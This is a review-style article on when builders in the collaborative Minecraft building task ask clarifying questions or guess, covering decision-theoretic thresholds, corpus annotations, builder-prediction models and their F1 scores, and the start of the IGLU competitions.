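# Asking or guessing: clarifying questions in collaborative Minecraft building

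## The building task and the builder's three options

Minecraft is a popular video game in which players build with cube-shaped blocks. Since 2019, researchers have used a collaborative building task in the game to study how people and computer programs carry out instructions in everyday language. The task has two players. The architect looks at a finished structure of coloured blocks and describes it to the builder, who never sees it and has to reproduce it from the description. Architects regularly leave out details, such as a colour or the height of a tower. The builder can ask about a missing detail or guess it. Asking takes up the architect's time, while a wrong guess means having to remove blocks.

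### What each player sees

*Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) introduced the task and the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, a record of 509 games between pairs of people. *BAP v2* (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an overhaul of the builder's half of the task, describes the architect's two windows, one showing the target structure and the other showing the builder at work. The architect can move around the builder's world to see it from any side, but stays invisible and cannot place or remove blocks.

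The builder starts with 120 blocks, twenty each of red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, and may place or remove them inside a region 11 cells wide, 11 deep and 9 high (often written 11 × 9 × 11, with the height in the middle). The builder can put any of the six colours into each of the 1,089 cells or clear it, which gives 7,623 possible actions. A new block has to touch the ground or another block, but it stays in place if the builder later removes its support. A little over half of the target structures contain blocks that float in this way.

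The builder learns about the target only through a text chat. The architect cannot point or put down a sample block, and the players cannot use coordinates because the software numbers every cell but does not show them the numbers. So architects use phrases such as "two more in the same direction" or "one up", which make sense only to someone who knows where the builder is standing and what the builder did last. *MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) labels what such phrases refer to in about a hundred of the games. It gives the example of an architect who called a whole green pillar "the green block". The builder first took this to mean the top block of the pillar, then asked.

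The rules don't limit the conversation, so the builder may ask anything at any time. The task is complete when the builder's structure matches the target, regardless of where it stands in the region or which way it faces. If the architect opens with "place a red block on the ground", the builder therefore doesn't need to know the exact position.

### One instruction, three responses

Suppose the builder has just laid a row of four green blocks, and the architect types, "Now put a block on top of each end." The instruction specifies how many blocks to add and where to put them, but not their colour. This makes it underspecified, meaning that it lacks information the builder needs.

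A builder who does only what the architect literally said will place two blocks of any colour, such as blue because it comes first in the inventory. A builder who asks will type "which colour?", wait for the architect to answer "yellow", and then place two yellow blocks. A builder who tries to work out what the architect meant will probably choose green, because an architect who wanted a change of colour would normally have mentioned it. That choice is wrong here because the target has yellow ends. If the ends had been green, the same reasoning would have produced the right structure without a question, and asking would have wasted both players' time.

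Choosing green is a contextual inference, because the builder fills in the missing colour from what came before. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) write that builders in block-building games usually assume a new piece has the same colour and size as the last one unless the architect says otherwise. They also describe a game in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus where this assumption failed. The architect asked for another block on a finished row, the builder reused the most recent colour, and the architect overruled the choice in the next message. Linguists call this kind of inference cancelable. The architect in the example can add "yellow ones, I mean" without contradicting the original sentence, whereas "only on the left end, I mean" would contradict it.

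In practice the three responses overlap. Every block in the inventory has a colour, so a builder who means to do only what the architect said still has to pick a colour by some rule. Even taking the first one in the inventory amounts to a poorly founded guess about what the architect wants.

The builder can also place a block as a way of asking, because the architect is watching. In a dialogue from *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* (2024), the architect asks for a stone on the ground without naming a colour. The builder puts down a blue one, then asks what colour it should be, and places a red one after the architect answers. In another dialogue, the builder makes several attempts and asks "correct?" each time. This is a confirmation question, which checks something the builder has already done, whereas a clarification question such as "Which colour?" asks what the instruction means.

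### When a question pays

Decision theory supplies a simple test for choosing between the question and the guess. Let p be the probability that the builder's best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess compared with a right one, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. A builder who guesses loses (1 − p)L on average. A builder who asks loses c every time and makes no mistake. Asking therefore pays when

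(1 − p)L > c,

or, put differently, when p is below 1 − c/L.

Suppose that asking about the colour of the two blocks on the ends of the row, and getting an answer, takes 12 seconds of the players' time. Fixing a wrong colour takes 60, because the architect has to notice it and type a correction, and the builder has to replace both blocks. If the builder is 70% sure of green, guessing loses 0.3 × 60 = 18 seconds on average, so the builder should ask. At 90%, the average loss falls to 6 seconds, so the builder should guess. The break-even point is 80%, but it is lower when mistakes take less time to fix. If fixing the colour took only 20 seconds, a builder who was 70% sure would lose 6 seconds on average by guessing, and so should guess.

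*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) calls the same quantity expected regret: the amount an agent stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. This is also the most that a complete answer could be worth. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule that also covers partial answers. The agent estimates how well it could do after hearing an answer, averaged over the possible answers, and subtracts how well it could do now. It asks only if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026) applies the simple version to a block-building benchmark that deducts points for errors and for questions, and gets a threshold of 75%.

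Uncertainty alone does not justify a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value if its answer would change neither what the agent believes nor what it does. A builder who needs a temporary support under a floating block may not know which colour the architect would prefer, but has no reason to ask because the support will be removed.

People seem to follow the rule roughly. Tsvilodub and colleagues had about 120 participants read scenarios containing an order, such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets, and rate how likely they would be to ask or to act. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when the order left some doubt, but did not rise further with more doubt. They also rose, though by less, when a mistake would be serious, such as taking a sledgehammer to the wrong door. A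 threshold for asking would produce this plateau if both levels of doubt were already above it. However, participants only rated imagined behaviour and faced no consequences for a wrong choice.

The simple rule assumes that the answer is correct. Whitten and colleagues found otherwise with an architect that was itself a language model. Vague questions such as "How many blocks should be in the stack?" drew a wrong answer 23% of the time, because the architect could not identify the stack in question. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, works out the correction for a choice between two options: asking now costs its price plus the error rate of the answer, and the sum has to come in below the error of the best guess. In the example of the green row, a 23% error rate adds about 14 seconds to the 12 that the question already costs, and the builder who is 70% sure should guess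 after all. (A builder who weighs the answer against its own earlier opinion, instead of simply obeying it, can do somewhat better.)

The cost c also varies from moment to moment. Players do not have to take turns in the Minecraft chat, so a question can arrive while the architect is typing the next instruction. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research on human–computer interaction which found that the timing of an interruption affected the outcome of a task, and that people needed time to recover from a badly timed one.

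The calculation also covers only a single turn. A question early in a game can be worth more than it saves at the time, because an answer like "always the last colour unless I say so" settles every later instruction of the same kind, while "yellow" settles only two blocks. The builder can also learn such a rule from a wrong guess if the architect corrects it, and an architect who watches every block go down is well placed to do so. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that takes such corrections into account. In question answering with simulated users, it asked fewer questions when the user could correct a wrong answer, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. Its estimate still looks only one step ahead, which the paper lists as a limitation.

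### Ambiguity and incompetence

Asking what the architect meant helps only if the builder doesn't already know. In *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023) call an instruction ambiguous if a human builder asked about it. Usually the instruction leaves out a colour or number, or uses a description, such as "the red ones", that fits several structures on the grid or none. The architect's reply can resolve any of these problems, but it can't help a builder who knows that the red block goes to the left of the green one and still puts it on the right.

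Researchers usually score artificial builders by F1, which compares the net changes a model makes to the grid with the changes a human builder made at the same point in a game. Precision (P) is the share of the model's changes that match the human's, recall (R) is the share of the human's changes that the model reproduced, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If the human placed four blocks and the model placed five, three of which match in both colour and cell, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

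Jayannavar and colleagues used this measure on a test set without ambiguous instructions. They checked 1,616 items from the human games by hand and dropped 461, including 418 that did not make clear what to build next. On the remaining 1,155 items, which all had a clear instruction and a correct result to compare against, their best model scored only 53.0 out of 100. They identify spatial reasoning as the main bottleneck.

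Whitten and colleagues worked around the same weakness. Their builder, which ran on the small language model GPT-4o-mini, got 65.9% of structures right when the model had to supply all three coordinates of every block, and 94.6% when ordinary program code calculated the height instead. The builder could ask questions in both versions, so the gain did not come from a better understanding of what the architect wanted. The problem is smaller when instructions are simple enough. Given short instructions written by Bila and colleagues, three language models from 2025 built more than 95% of the fully specified structures correctly. In that setting, a wrong structure after an incomplete instruction can reasonably be attributed to the missing information.

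To apply the decision rule, an artificial builder has to get p from its own confidence. A builder is well calibrated when that confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 guesses it makes with 70% confidence are correct. An overconfident builder will guess when it should ask. Naszádi and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a listener has to pick one of two objects from a one-word message. If the word is "yellow" and both objects are yellow, the right confidence is 0.5. A single neural network picked correctly half the time, but its confidence was often much higher. Averaging ten networks brought the confidence closer to 0.5.

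Even when p is well calibrated, the builder can't tell from it why its guess might be wrong. In the Minecraft task, Naszádi and colleagues found that their builder's uncertainty rose as the dialogue grew longer, including over a range where its accuracy hardly changed. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández found that a model's uncertainty in a collaborative dialogue task did not match when people seek clarification. A builder that asks whenever its confidence drops will sometimes question a clear instruction.

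## How human builders asked, checked and guessed

Much of the evidence about how people handle unclear instructions in this task comes from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. Narayan-Chen and colleagues recorded its 509 games over about three weeks with 40 student volunteers whose experience of Minecraft varied. In each hour-and-a-half session, pairs played a short warm-up round and then tried to finish as many structures as they could in the time left. Volunteers who came back for more sessions usually got a new partner and played both roles about equally often, and nobody saw the same target twice.

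The researchers asked architects not to overwhelm the builder, and to give the builder time to reply or build before continuing. They asked builders to follow the instructions as faithfully as possible, which may have made some of them reluctant to guess. They asked both players to talk naturally but avoid idle chat.

The 150 targets ranged from 6 to 68 blocks, with an average of 23.5, and the players completed all of them. The corpus contains 15,926 chat messages. An average game took 8.55 minutes, during which the architect sent 22.5 messages of about eight words each and the builder sent 8.2 messages of about three words. The builder also made 49.5 block moves, counting each placement and each removal as one, which is about twice the number of blocks in the average target. Placing a block and then removing it takes two moves, so the 26 extra moves correspond to roughly 13 such blocks per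 game. Some were temporary supports for floating blocks. Others came from mistakes, guesses that the architect rejected, and inefficient building, which Narayan-Chen and colleagues saw in many games.

### What builders typed

In *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022) assigned each of the builders' 4,904 messages to exactly one of eight types, partly to train a program to decide when to ask.

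| Type | Messages | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-level question | 914 | 18.6% | "What color?" |
| Task-level question | 252 | 5.1% | "What are we building?" |
| Verification question | 1,021 | 20.8% | "Is this the cross you wanted?" |
| Display of understanding | 1,296 | 26.4% | "No problem. Knew what you meant" |
| Greeting | 808 | 16.5% | "Hello!" |
| Status update | 101 | 2.1% | "I don't have enough green to continue." |
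| Suggestion | 59 | 1.2% | "In the future we can call these donuts or something" |
| Other | 453 | 9.2% | "I got my first job from Minecraft." |

The first three types are questions, and together they make up 45% of what builders typed, or about four messages a game. In an instruction-level question, the builder asks the architect to clarify an earlier instruction. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) quotes several from the games. One architect wanted two blocks on either side of a yellow one to make a T, and the builder asked, "what color blocks?" Another asked for two orange blocks to the right of the last one, and the builder asked "how should they be oriented".

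A task-level question asks for the next instruction or for a description of the whole structure. Shi and colleagues count both types as clarification questions. Their verification questions are the same as confirmation questions.

Builders therefore checked finished work slightly more often than they asked about an instruction, but most of the time they did neither. *Collaborative Construction and Communication in Minecraft* (Hockenmaier, Narayan-Chen and Jayannavar, 2020) reports about 6,600 building sequences in the corpus, where a sequence is the block moves a builder makes between one stretch of conversation and the next. Even if each of the 2,187 questions belonged to a different sequence, about two-thirds of the sequences would have no question.

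A builder who asks "like this?" also isn't necessarily in doubt. Madge and colleagues read many of these questions as a polite way of saying that the work is finished and the builder is ready for a correction or the next instruction. On that reading, some of the 1,021 verification questions were closer to reports of finished work than to checks on a guess.

Some builders asked questions to get ahead of the architect. Madge and colleagues found them interrupting a series of instructions with questions like "Are we repeating the pattern with orange and yellow?" If the answer is yes, the builder can go on without waiting for the remaining steps, and the architect has less to type. Builders sometimes went ahead without asking. Narayan-Chen and colleagues quote one who wrote, "I think I know what you want. Let me try," and carried on building.

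### A second annotation

Thompson, Hunter and Asher (2024), in *Discourse Structure for the Minecraft Corpus*, labelled the same conversations differently. They linked each message and each run of block moves to the earlier messages or moves it responded to, and named the link. For example, a run of moves may be the *result* of an instruction, and a message may be a *correction* of a run of moves. Their annotation contains 960 clarification questions and 999 confirmation questions.

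Clarification and confirmation questions differ mainly in what they respond to. In the breakdown published with the data, all 960 clarification questions link back to something a player typed, while 956 of the 999 confirmation questions link back to block moves. Shi and colleagues instead classified messages by what the builder was requesting and gave each message only one type, so their labels don't record which instruction or which blocks a question was about.

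A message can also have more than one link. *Llamipa* (Thompson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the builder places two blocks and asks, "like that?" The architect replies, "not quite," which both answers the question and corrects the moves. Shi and colleagues annotated only the builder's side of the conversation, so their scheme has a label for the builder's question but none for the reply.

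Shi and colleagues' two types of clarification question add up to 1,166, about 200 more than Thompson, Hunter and Asher counted. Part of the gap may come from task-level questions such as "What's next?", where builders want new information rather than the meaning of an earlier message. The counts of the underlying material also differ. Hockenmaier and colleagues report 4,400 builder messages, while Shi and colleagues annotated 4,904. Madge and colleagues report 547 dialogues in the discourse annotation, compared with 509 in the original corpus. The balance between the types of question is more reliable than the totals, because in both annotations builders checked their work about as often as they asked what an instruction meant.

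As a rough measure of repair, the discourse annotation contains 964 links in which a message corrects the builder's moves, almost exactly one for every clarification question. Better questions could not have prevented all of these corrections, because builders also misplaced blocks after clear instructions. In a smaller sample of 100 messages by human architects, three experienced players found that 12% answered a question and 23% corrected or clarified something, which could include the architect's own earlier message.

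Questions were also unevenly spread across games. In a subset of about 100 games, Madge and colleagues found that 77% had at least one clarification question, where the builder asked what an instruction meant, and 75% had at least one confirmation question.

### Building first and checking afterwards

In one of the games that Madge and colleagues quote, the architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one". This could have meant the block the builder had just placed or an earlier one. The builder started building without asking which. "Not the one you just placed," the architect wrote. The builder then moved the blocks and asked, "like that?"

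The repair took one message from the architect and a second round of building. Madge and colleagues don't give the number of blocks, but if there was one on each side and both were wrong, the builder needed four extra moves to remove two blocks and place two. The check at the end added another message, plus any reply. Asking "which one?" at the start would have taken two messages (the question and its answer) and no extra moves.

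The builder's wrong guess made little difference to the architect, who would have typed one short message either way, because "Not the one you just placed" could also have answered a question. The builder had to move some extra blocks but didn't have to type a question. It is debatable whether the final check counts as extra work caused by the wrong guess, since builders often typed "like that?" after a correct first attempt too.

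In a second game, a wrong guess again took only one message to correct, but it required more rebuilding. The architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead. The architect replied, "that but on the other side," the builder made what Madge and colleagues call an extensive revision, and the architect approved it with "there". Jayannavar and colleagues report that an average building sequence has 4.3 moves. By comparison, moving four blocks from the wrong side would take eight moves, and "extensive" suggests that this revision took more.

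A specific question would probably have been worthwhile here. The architect's correction repeated the original instruction almost word for word, so a builder who had asked "what do you mean?" might have received the same words again. Asking the architect to choose between two named sides would have been safer.

In *MDC-R*, Madge and colleagues quote a well-timed question from one game. The architect told the builder to walk to the right side of a yellow triangle. The builder asked, "my right?" and the architect answered, "Now your left, sorry." These two short messages corrected the architect's mistake before the builder placed any blocks on the wrong side.

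But builders who asked first sometimes had to rebuild anyway. In a game that Hockenmaier and colleagues use as an example, the builder had made a shape like a 7, and the architect wanted "a yellow 6" whose long edge lined up with the stem of the 7. The builder asked, "where does the 6 start?" The architect answered, "behind the 7 from your perspective." The builder then knew which side of the 7 to build on, but could still get the exact position wrong. The builder put the whole 6 in the wrong place, and the architect had to correct it, saying "too much overlap unfortunately".

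### Why the games don't settle whether asking was worth it

Wrong guesses are easier to spot in the chat than right ones, because a wrong guess leaves a correction, while a right one looks the same as following a clear instruction. The first two games are therefore not enough to show that builders should have asked more. Nobody knows how often a builder correctly guessed what "the previous one" meant and saved both players a question. Madge and colleagues chose their examples to show how people and language models respond to ambiguity, and state that they did not measure whether asking was useful.

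Measuring a question's effect would require seeing the same game with and without the question. At least three pairs built each target in the corpus, but every architect described the target differently and the builders soon had different blocks in front of them, so no two builders faced the same unclear instruction in the same situation. Comparing games with many questions to games with few doesn't solve the problem, because a complicated target is likely to produce more questions and more mistakes. The games with the most questions could therefore have the most repairs even if every question helped. A fair test would stop the game at an unclear instruction, then let some builders ask and make others guess.

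Asking and guessing also had unusually mild consequences in these games. The architect had no other work to do, was already watching, and could often answer in a word or two. The average game lasted eight and a half minutes and had about 80 messages and block moves, or a little over 6 seconds for each. At that rate, four questions and four answers took roughly less than a minute, though typing a sentence usually takes longer than placing a block. The players had some reason to hurry, since they were trying to finish as many structures as possible, but Narayan-Chen and colleagues describe no penalty for a question or a misplaced block.

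Mistakes were easy to correct for similar reasons. A block that the builder removed went back into the inventory, and the architect could point out an error as soon as it appeared. Under the decision rule from the previous section, the small loss from a wrong guess favours guessing. Building first and checking afterwards may have been sensible in these games, but it would be much riskier if the blocks were glued in place or the architect came back only at the end of the day.

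## Builders trained to execute, and then to ask

The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus records every block and every message, so researchers can train programs to copy what human builders did. The earliest programs copied only the building, so they could follow instructions but could not ask questions. Shi and colleagues then trained a model to also copy when the builders asked questions.

### Predicting the builder's next blocks

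*Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue* (Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier, 2020) defined the builder action prediction task. Each item in the task is one run of block moves between two stretches of chat in a human game. The model receives the conversation and the blocks as they stood before the run, and has to predict the moves. The test set has 1,616 items, whose target structures do not appear in the training games.

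Every item comes from a moment when a person decided to build, so the model never has to decide whether it has enough information to start. The 2020 paper did not address when the model should speak, leaving that to future work.

Its model uses one neural network for the conversation and another for the grid. It predicts one action at a time, updating the grid after each, until it predicts that the run is over. It also receives the builder's position and viewing direction, because words like "left" depend on them.

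The F1 score counts only net changes, so it ignores blocks that the builder placed and removed within the same run, such as temporary supports and misclicks. Jayannavar and colleagues also considered counting the edits needed to turn the model's structure into the human's, but that would favour models that place few blocks, because a misplaced block takes two edits to fix and a missing block takes one. A model that was right less than half the time would do best by placing nothing.

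The 2020 model scored 21.2 out of 100, and language models later did much better. In *Nebula*, Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, on the human games and gave it everything that had happened in the game so far. In *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation for Situated Action Generation*, Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024) got almost the same score from GPT-4 without further training. For each test instruction, they found the three most similar instructions in the training games and put them in the prompt, along with the moves the human builders made in response.

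In *BAP v2*, Jayannavar and colleagues revised the test and trained a model called Llama-CRAFTS. They added about 37,600 items from simulated games to the training data and gave the model the builder's position, which Nebula lacked. Either change alone raised the score by less than one point, but together they raised it from 47.0 to 52.5. Adding a list of the blocks already on the grid brought it to 53.0.

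| Builder | Method | F1, original test | F1, BAP v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | Small networks trained on the human games | 21.2 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | Three similar examples in the prompt | 39.0 | – |
| Nebula (2024) | Language model trained on the human games | 39.2 | 47.0 |
| Llama-CRAFTS (2025) | Simulated games, builder's position and block list added | – | 53.0 |

These models cannot ask questions, but they can use the answers that human builders received. Chaturvedi and colleagues trained a version of Nebula on only the stretch of conversation that began with the current instruction, including any questions, answers and corrections. In 254 test items, this stretch contained more than the context used in 2020, which was the previous instruction, the moves that followed it and the latest messages. On those items, the model scored 34.9 with the full stretch and 31.1 with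 the 2020 context. The experiment did not separate answers from the architect's corrections, so the corrections may have contributed as much to the gain as the answers did.

### One human's moves as the answer key

If the architect says "put a tower in a corner", any of the four corners is correct, but a model gets credit in the F1 score only if it picks the one the human builder chose.

The 2020 paper acknowledged this problem with a similar example, in which the architect asks for a red block on the ground next to a blue one. Four cells fit that description. If human builders chose among them at random, a model that followed the instruction perfectly would match the human one time in four. If the instruction also left out the colour, the model would match one time in 24. But people have habits, which a model can learn from the training games. Some, such as reusing the last colour, help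 the model infer what the architect wants, but learning a preference for one corner raises the score without making the model better at following instructions.

Questions from human builders also distort the reference, because a message from the builder ends the item. In one game from the 2020 paper, the architect described a diagonal staircase with four steps. The builder put down one red block and asked, "diagonal staircase with this orientation?" The reference for that item is a single block. A model that built a four-block staircase, including that block, would have a precision of 0.25, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.4, even if the staircase was what the architect wanted.

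In another example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, the architect asked for a yellow block beside the third block from the ground. The builder put it at height 4 and asked, "there?" Heights in the grid start at 1, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have chosen height 3 and scored zero. After asking, the builder tried height 3, then moved the block back to 4.

Kranti and colleagues found that in 23.3% of turns the builder placed a block and later removed it, and they count these as builder mistakes that lower the model's score. That probably overstates the problem, because some of the blocks must have been temporary supports, and a score based on net changes ignores both mistakes and supports that were later removed.

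#### Accepting more than one answer

Chaturvedi and colleagues responded by writing 1,368 simple instructions and checking the results with rules. For a tower in a corner, the rules test whether the blocks form a vertical stack and whether the stack stands in any of the four corners. Nebula built every tower and row correctly, but only 59% of squares and none of the diamonds. When it built the right shape and the instruction specified a location, it got the location right only 38% of the time. The strict score had counted some correct answers as wrong, but many of Nebula's errors were real.

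Jayannavar and colleagues kept the human games and cleaned up the test instead. Besides removing the unclear items, they corrected 149 human structures, usually by using the blocks in place after the builder had finished an interrupted run or fixed a mistake. They removed another 43 structures that they could not repair. On 84 items where the grid was empty and the architect had not specified a position, they shifted and rotated the model's structure to fit the human's as closely as possible before scoring it. These changes raised Nebula's score by almost 8 points, more than the 6-point gap between it and Llama-CRAFTS.

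They also scored separate parts of each action. Llama-CRAFTS scored 81.2 for colour but only 53.8 for location, which is consistent with spatial reasoning being the bottleneck.

*MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) drops the reference structure. It has 723 building instructions, many as open as "Build an arch bridge", and uses programs to check properties such as material, size and whether every block connects to the ground. Any structure that passes counts as correct. The best of the four 2025 language models tested, GPT-5 mini, passed all the required checks on 39.6% of the tasks. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering solved about 90% of a 25-task sample.

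MineCEraft does not assume that the builder can speak, and for many of its tasks a question would have little value. Any bridge that meets the requirements will do, for example, because no one has a particular one in mind. In the collaborative game, however, the architect has one structure to reproduce. Suppose a red block already stands in one corner and the architect asks for a tower in another. A tower in any of the three remaining corners would satisfy the instruction, but only one would match the target. Neither a rule that accepts all three nor the original F1 score compares the builder's work with the target. The rule gives full marks to guesses that the architect will have to correct, while the F1 score can give zero to a guess as reasonable as the human's.

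### A model that can choose to ask

Shi and colleagues' model can either build or speak. It works in four steps, taking the chat and the grid as input and outputting the type of action, its location and the colour of the block.

To read the dialogue, the model labels each message "architect" or "builder", joins the messages, and cuts or pads the text to 100 tokens (mostly words). It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers from GloVe, a published collection in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. A recurrent network then processes the words in order, so the numbers for each word also reflect the words before it.

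The model first represents each of the grid's 1,089 cells with eight numbers. Seven of them encode whether the cell is empty or which of the six colours it holds. The eighth marks cells changed by the last five moves, with higher values for more recent moves. Three layers of 3 × 3 × 3 filters then combine each cell with its neighbours, so the final numbers for a cell also reflect blocks up to three cells away. The model then adds a description of the last move to every cell. Unlike the 2020 model, it does not receive the builder's position or viewing direction.

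**Connecting words and cells.** To follow "put a yellow block on the green tower", the model has to connect "green tower" with certain cells. It does this through cross-attention. For each word, it calculates a score s for every cell and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

With only three cells and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight and adds up the results to get a summary of the cells most relevant to the word. It computes a summary of the words for each cell in the same way. Between these steps, it also summarizes the other words for each word and the other cells for each cell. The model masks cells where the rules do not allow a new block.

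The model turns the numbers for each cell into a probability that the next move belongs there. It averages the numbers for all the words to get probabilities for the six colours and for the type of action. This replaces one choice among 7,623 possible actions with three smaller choices.

Because the slots are separate, the model can give all six colours equal probability and still build. Naszádi and colleagues instead looked at whether a builder's uncertainty about its next action could show when to ask.

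Shi and colleagues first tested the model on building alone, where the action types were place, remove and stop. It scored 35.0, or 39.4 with extra training examples made by altering the human games. The 2020 model, retrained under the same conditions, scored between 16.1 and 18.7. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because at each step Shi and colleagues gave the model the human's earlier moves instead of its own. If the human was building a row of five, the model predicted the fourth block with the first three already in the right place, so its early mistakes could not affect later moves.

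### The test of when to ask

For the "learning to ask" test, Shi and colleagues turned off the location and colour slots, so the model only had to predict whether the human's next step was to build, ask a clarification question or do something else. In the 2,145 test cases, the human built 1,616 times, asked a clarification question 163 times and sent another kind of message 366 times. These other messages include greetings and confirmation questions such as "like this?" The model does not write a question, so the test measures only the timing.

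The paper reports percentages for each row. Multiplying them by the size of the row gives the counts below.

| What the human did | Cases | Model chose to build | Model chose to ask | Model chose other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 1,616 | 1,516 (93.8%) | 70 (4.3%) | 30 (1.9%) |
| Asked | 163 | 36 (22.1%) | 104 (63.8%) | 23 (14.1%) |
| Other message | 366 | 131 (35.8%) | 135 (36.9%) | 100 (27.3%) |
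| Total | 2,145 | 1,683 | 309 | 153 |

Shi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 80.05% (the counts give 80.2%). They note that most of the correct answers come from the cases where the human built. The overall figure means little, because a program that always chose to build would be right in 1,616 of 2,145 cases, or 75.3%, without reading the chat.

The model chose to ask at almost two-thirds of the points where humans asked a clarification question, but it also asked nearly twice as often as people did. About a third of its decisions to ask (104 of 309) matched a human clarification question. In the rest, the human was either building (70 cases) or typing something else (135).

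The model was better at predicting when to speak than which kind of message to send. The human and the model both spoke in 362 cases, and the model picked the right kind of message in 204 of them. Always picking "other" in those cases would have been right 235 times. Some of the errors may be harmless, since a model's "which side?" addresses much the same problem as a human's "this side?" The published figures do not show how many of the 135 mismatches were of this kind.

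The training method may explain some of the extra questions. Human builders built far more often than they spoke, so Shi and colleagues sampled the training cases to make building, questions and other messages equally common. This stops a model from ignoring the rarer types, but it also makes questions seem more common than they are. Suppose a model trained on such data gives a case a 60% probability of a question, 30% of building and 10% of another message, and these figures are well calibrated for the training data. Adjusting for how often each type occurs in the test set lowers the probability of a question to about 16%. Without this adjustment, the model would ask a question where a human would usually build. Shi and colleagues do not report a version with the adjustment.

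#### Building and asking together

In the joint task, one model had to both choose whether to build or speak and predict the blocks. Its building F1 was 28.4, compared with 35.0 for the execution-only model trained without extra examples.

The joint model scored lower than the execution-only model mainly because it built less. Its precision was only slightly lower, at 43.9 compared with 45.8, while its recall fell from 28.3 to 20.9. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of changes a model predicted for each change the human made. The execution-only model predicted about 62 changes for every 100 human changes, and the joint model predicted about 48.

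Asking may not account for all of the drop in performance. During training, Shi and colleagues gave the action type a weight of 0.8 and the location and colour 0.1 each, so the joint model's training put less emphasis on getting the blocks right. They do not report results with other weights.

It chose the correct type of action 72.3% of the time, less often than if it had always chosen to build. It recognised 60.9% of human questions and asked in 8.6% of the cases where the human built, about twice the rate in the separate test. The detailed figures are only approximate. The paper presents them as test results, but they correspond to whole numbers of cases only in the smaller validation set, and one row adds up to 104%.

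### Whether human questions are a fair target

Each label in the test records what one person did at one moment. Another builder might have guessed where this one asked, especially since the volunteers' experience with Minecraft varied. Researchers would have to show the same situation to several people to find out how predictable the questions are. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether finding 63.8% of the questions is a poor result or close to the best any model could do.

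Human builders also kept building in many situations where they could have asked. The 1,616 building cases are the same items that annotators checked for *BAP v2*, and the 418 unclear ones are more than twice the number of clarification questions in the test. Not all of these situations called for a question, because sometimes the architect had given no new instruction or may have been about to supply the missing details. But if a model asked at one of these points, the test counted it as an error.

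It is not known how many of the model's 70 questions in building cases fell among those 418 items. If all 70 did, and all were reasonable, the share of justified questions would rise from 34% to 56%. Jayannavar and colleagues removed the unclear items to measure execution. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes the building cases most useful for studying when to ask.

About a fifth of the human clarification questions in the corpus are task-level ones such as "What's next?", which don't concern unclear instructions. A model might predict many of these from the fact that the builder has finished the last instruction, without detecting any ambiguity.

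A larger limitation is that nobody answers the model's questions. When it asks one, the case ends, and the next case starts from the human's game, regardless of what the model did. A question therefore counts the same whether it would have prevented a mistake or wasted the architect's time. A guess made in place of a question also counts as an error, even if it would have been right.

The model's accuracy figure would be the same whether its choices saved time or wasted it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a question adds 12 seconds and a wrong guess adds 60. If the model's 70 questions in cases where the human built were all unnecessary, they would waste 14 minutes. In the 36 cases where the model built and the human asked, the model would save about 7 minutes if every guess was right and lose about 29 if every guess was wrong. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would have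 to let the model continue the game, answer its questions and compare the finished structure with the target.

Some later builders can ask questions without using human questions as training labels. In *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, the prompt lets the language model return a question along with its blocks. When a tester asked GPT-4 for a block on the ground, it asked for both the colour and the exact position. In the original game, the position of a first block would not matter. The paper gives examples of such questions but does not measure how often they were needed.

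The simulated games in *BAP v2* are another source of questions. The program that generates them occasionally leaves out a colour, location, size or orientation on purpose, then adds a question from the builder and an answer from the architect, so the reason for each question is known. Jayannavar and colleagues used the games only to train building, but they suggest the same data could help a model learn when to speak. A model trained only on these games might ask too often, because human builders often guess a missing colour from the context and the simulated builder never does.

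## The IGLU competitions of 2021 and 2022

IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) was a competition for artificial architects and builders, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Julia Kiseleva of Microsoft Research led the organising team, which also included people from Facebook, Amazon, the University of Amsterdam and two Russian institutes. The organisers based the task on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, and Julia Hockenmaier, one of the corpus's creators, sat on the advisory board.

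The aim was to develop "interactive agents", which *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines as agents that follow instructions correctly, ask for clarification when needed and quickly adapt newly learned skills. A full test of asking for clarification would let a builder ask a question, give it the answer and then check what it built. The organisers thought the whole problem might be too complex for a single task, so they divided it into parts.

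### 2021: the architect and the silent builder

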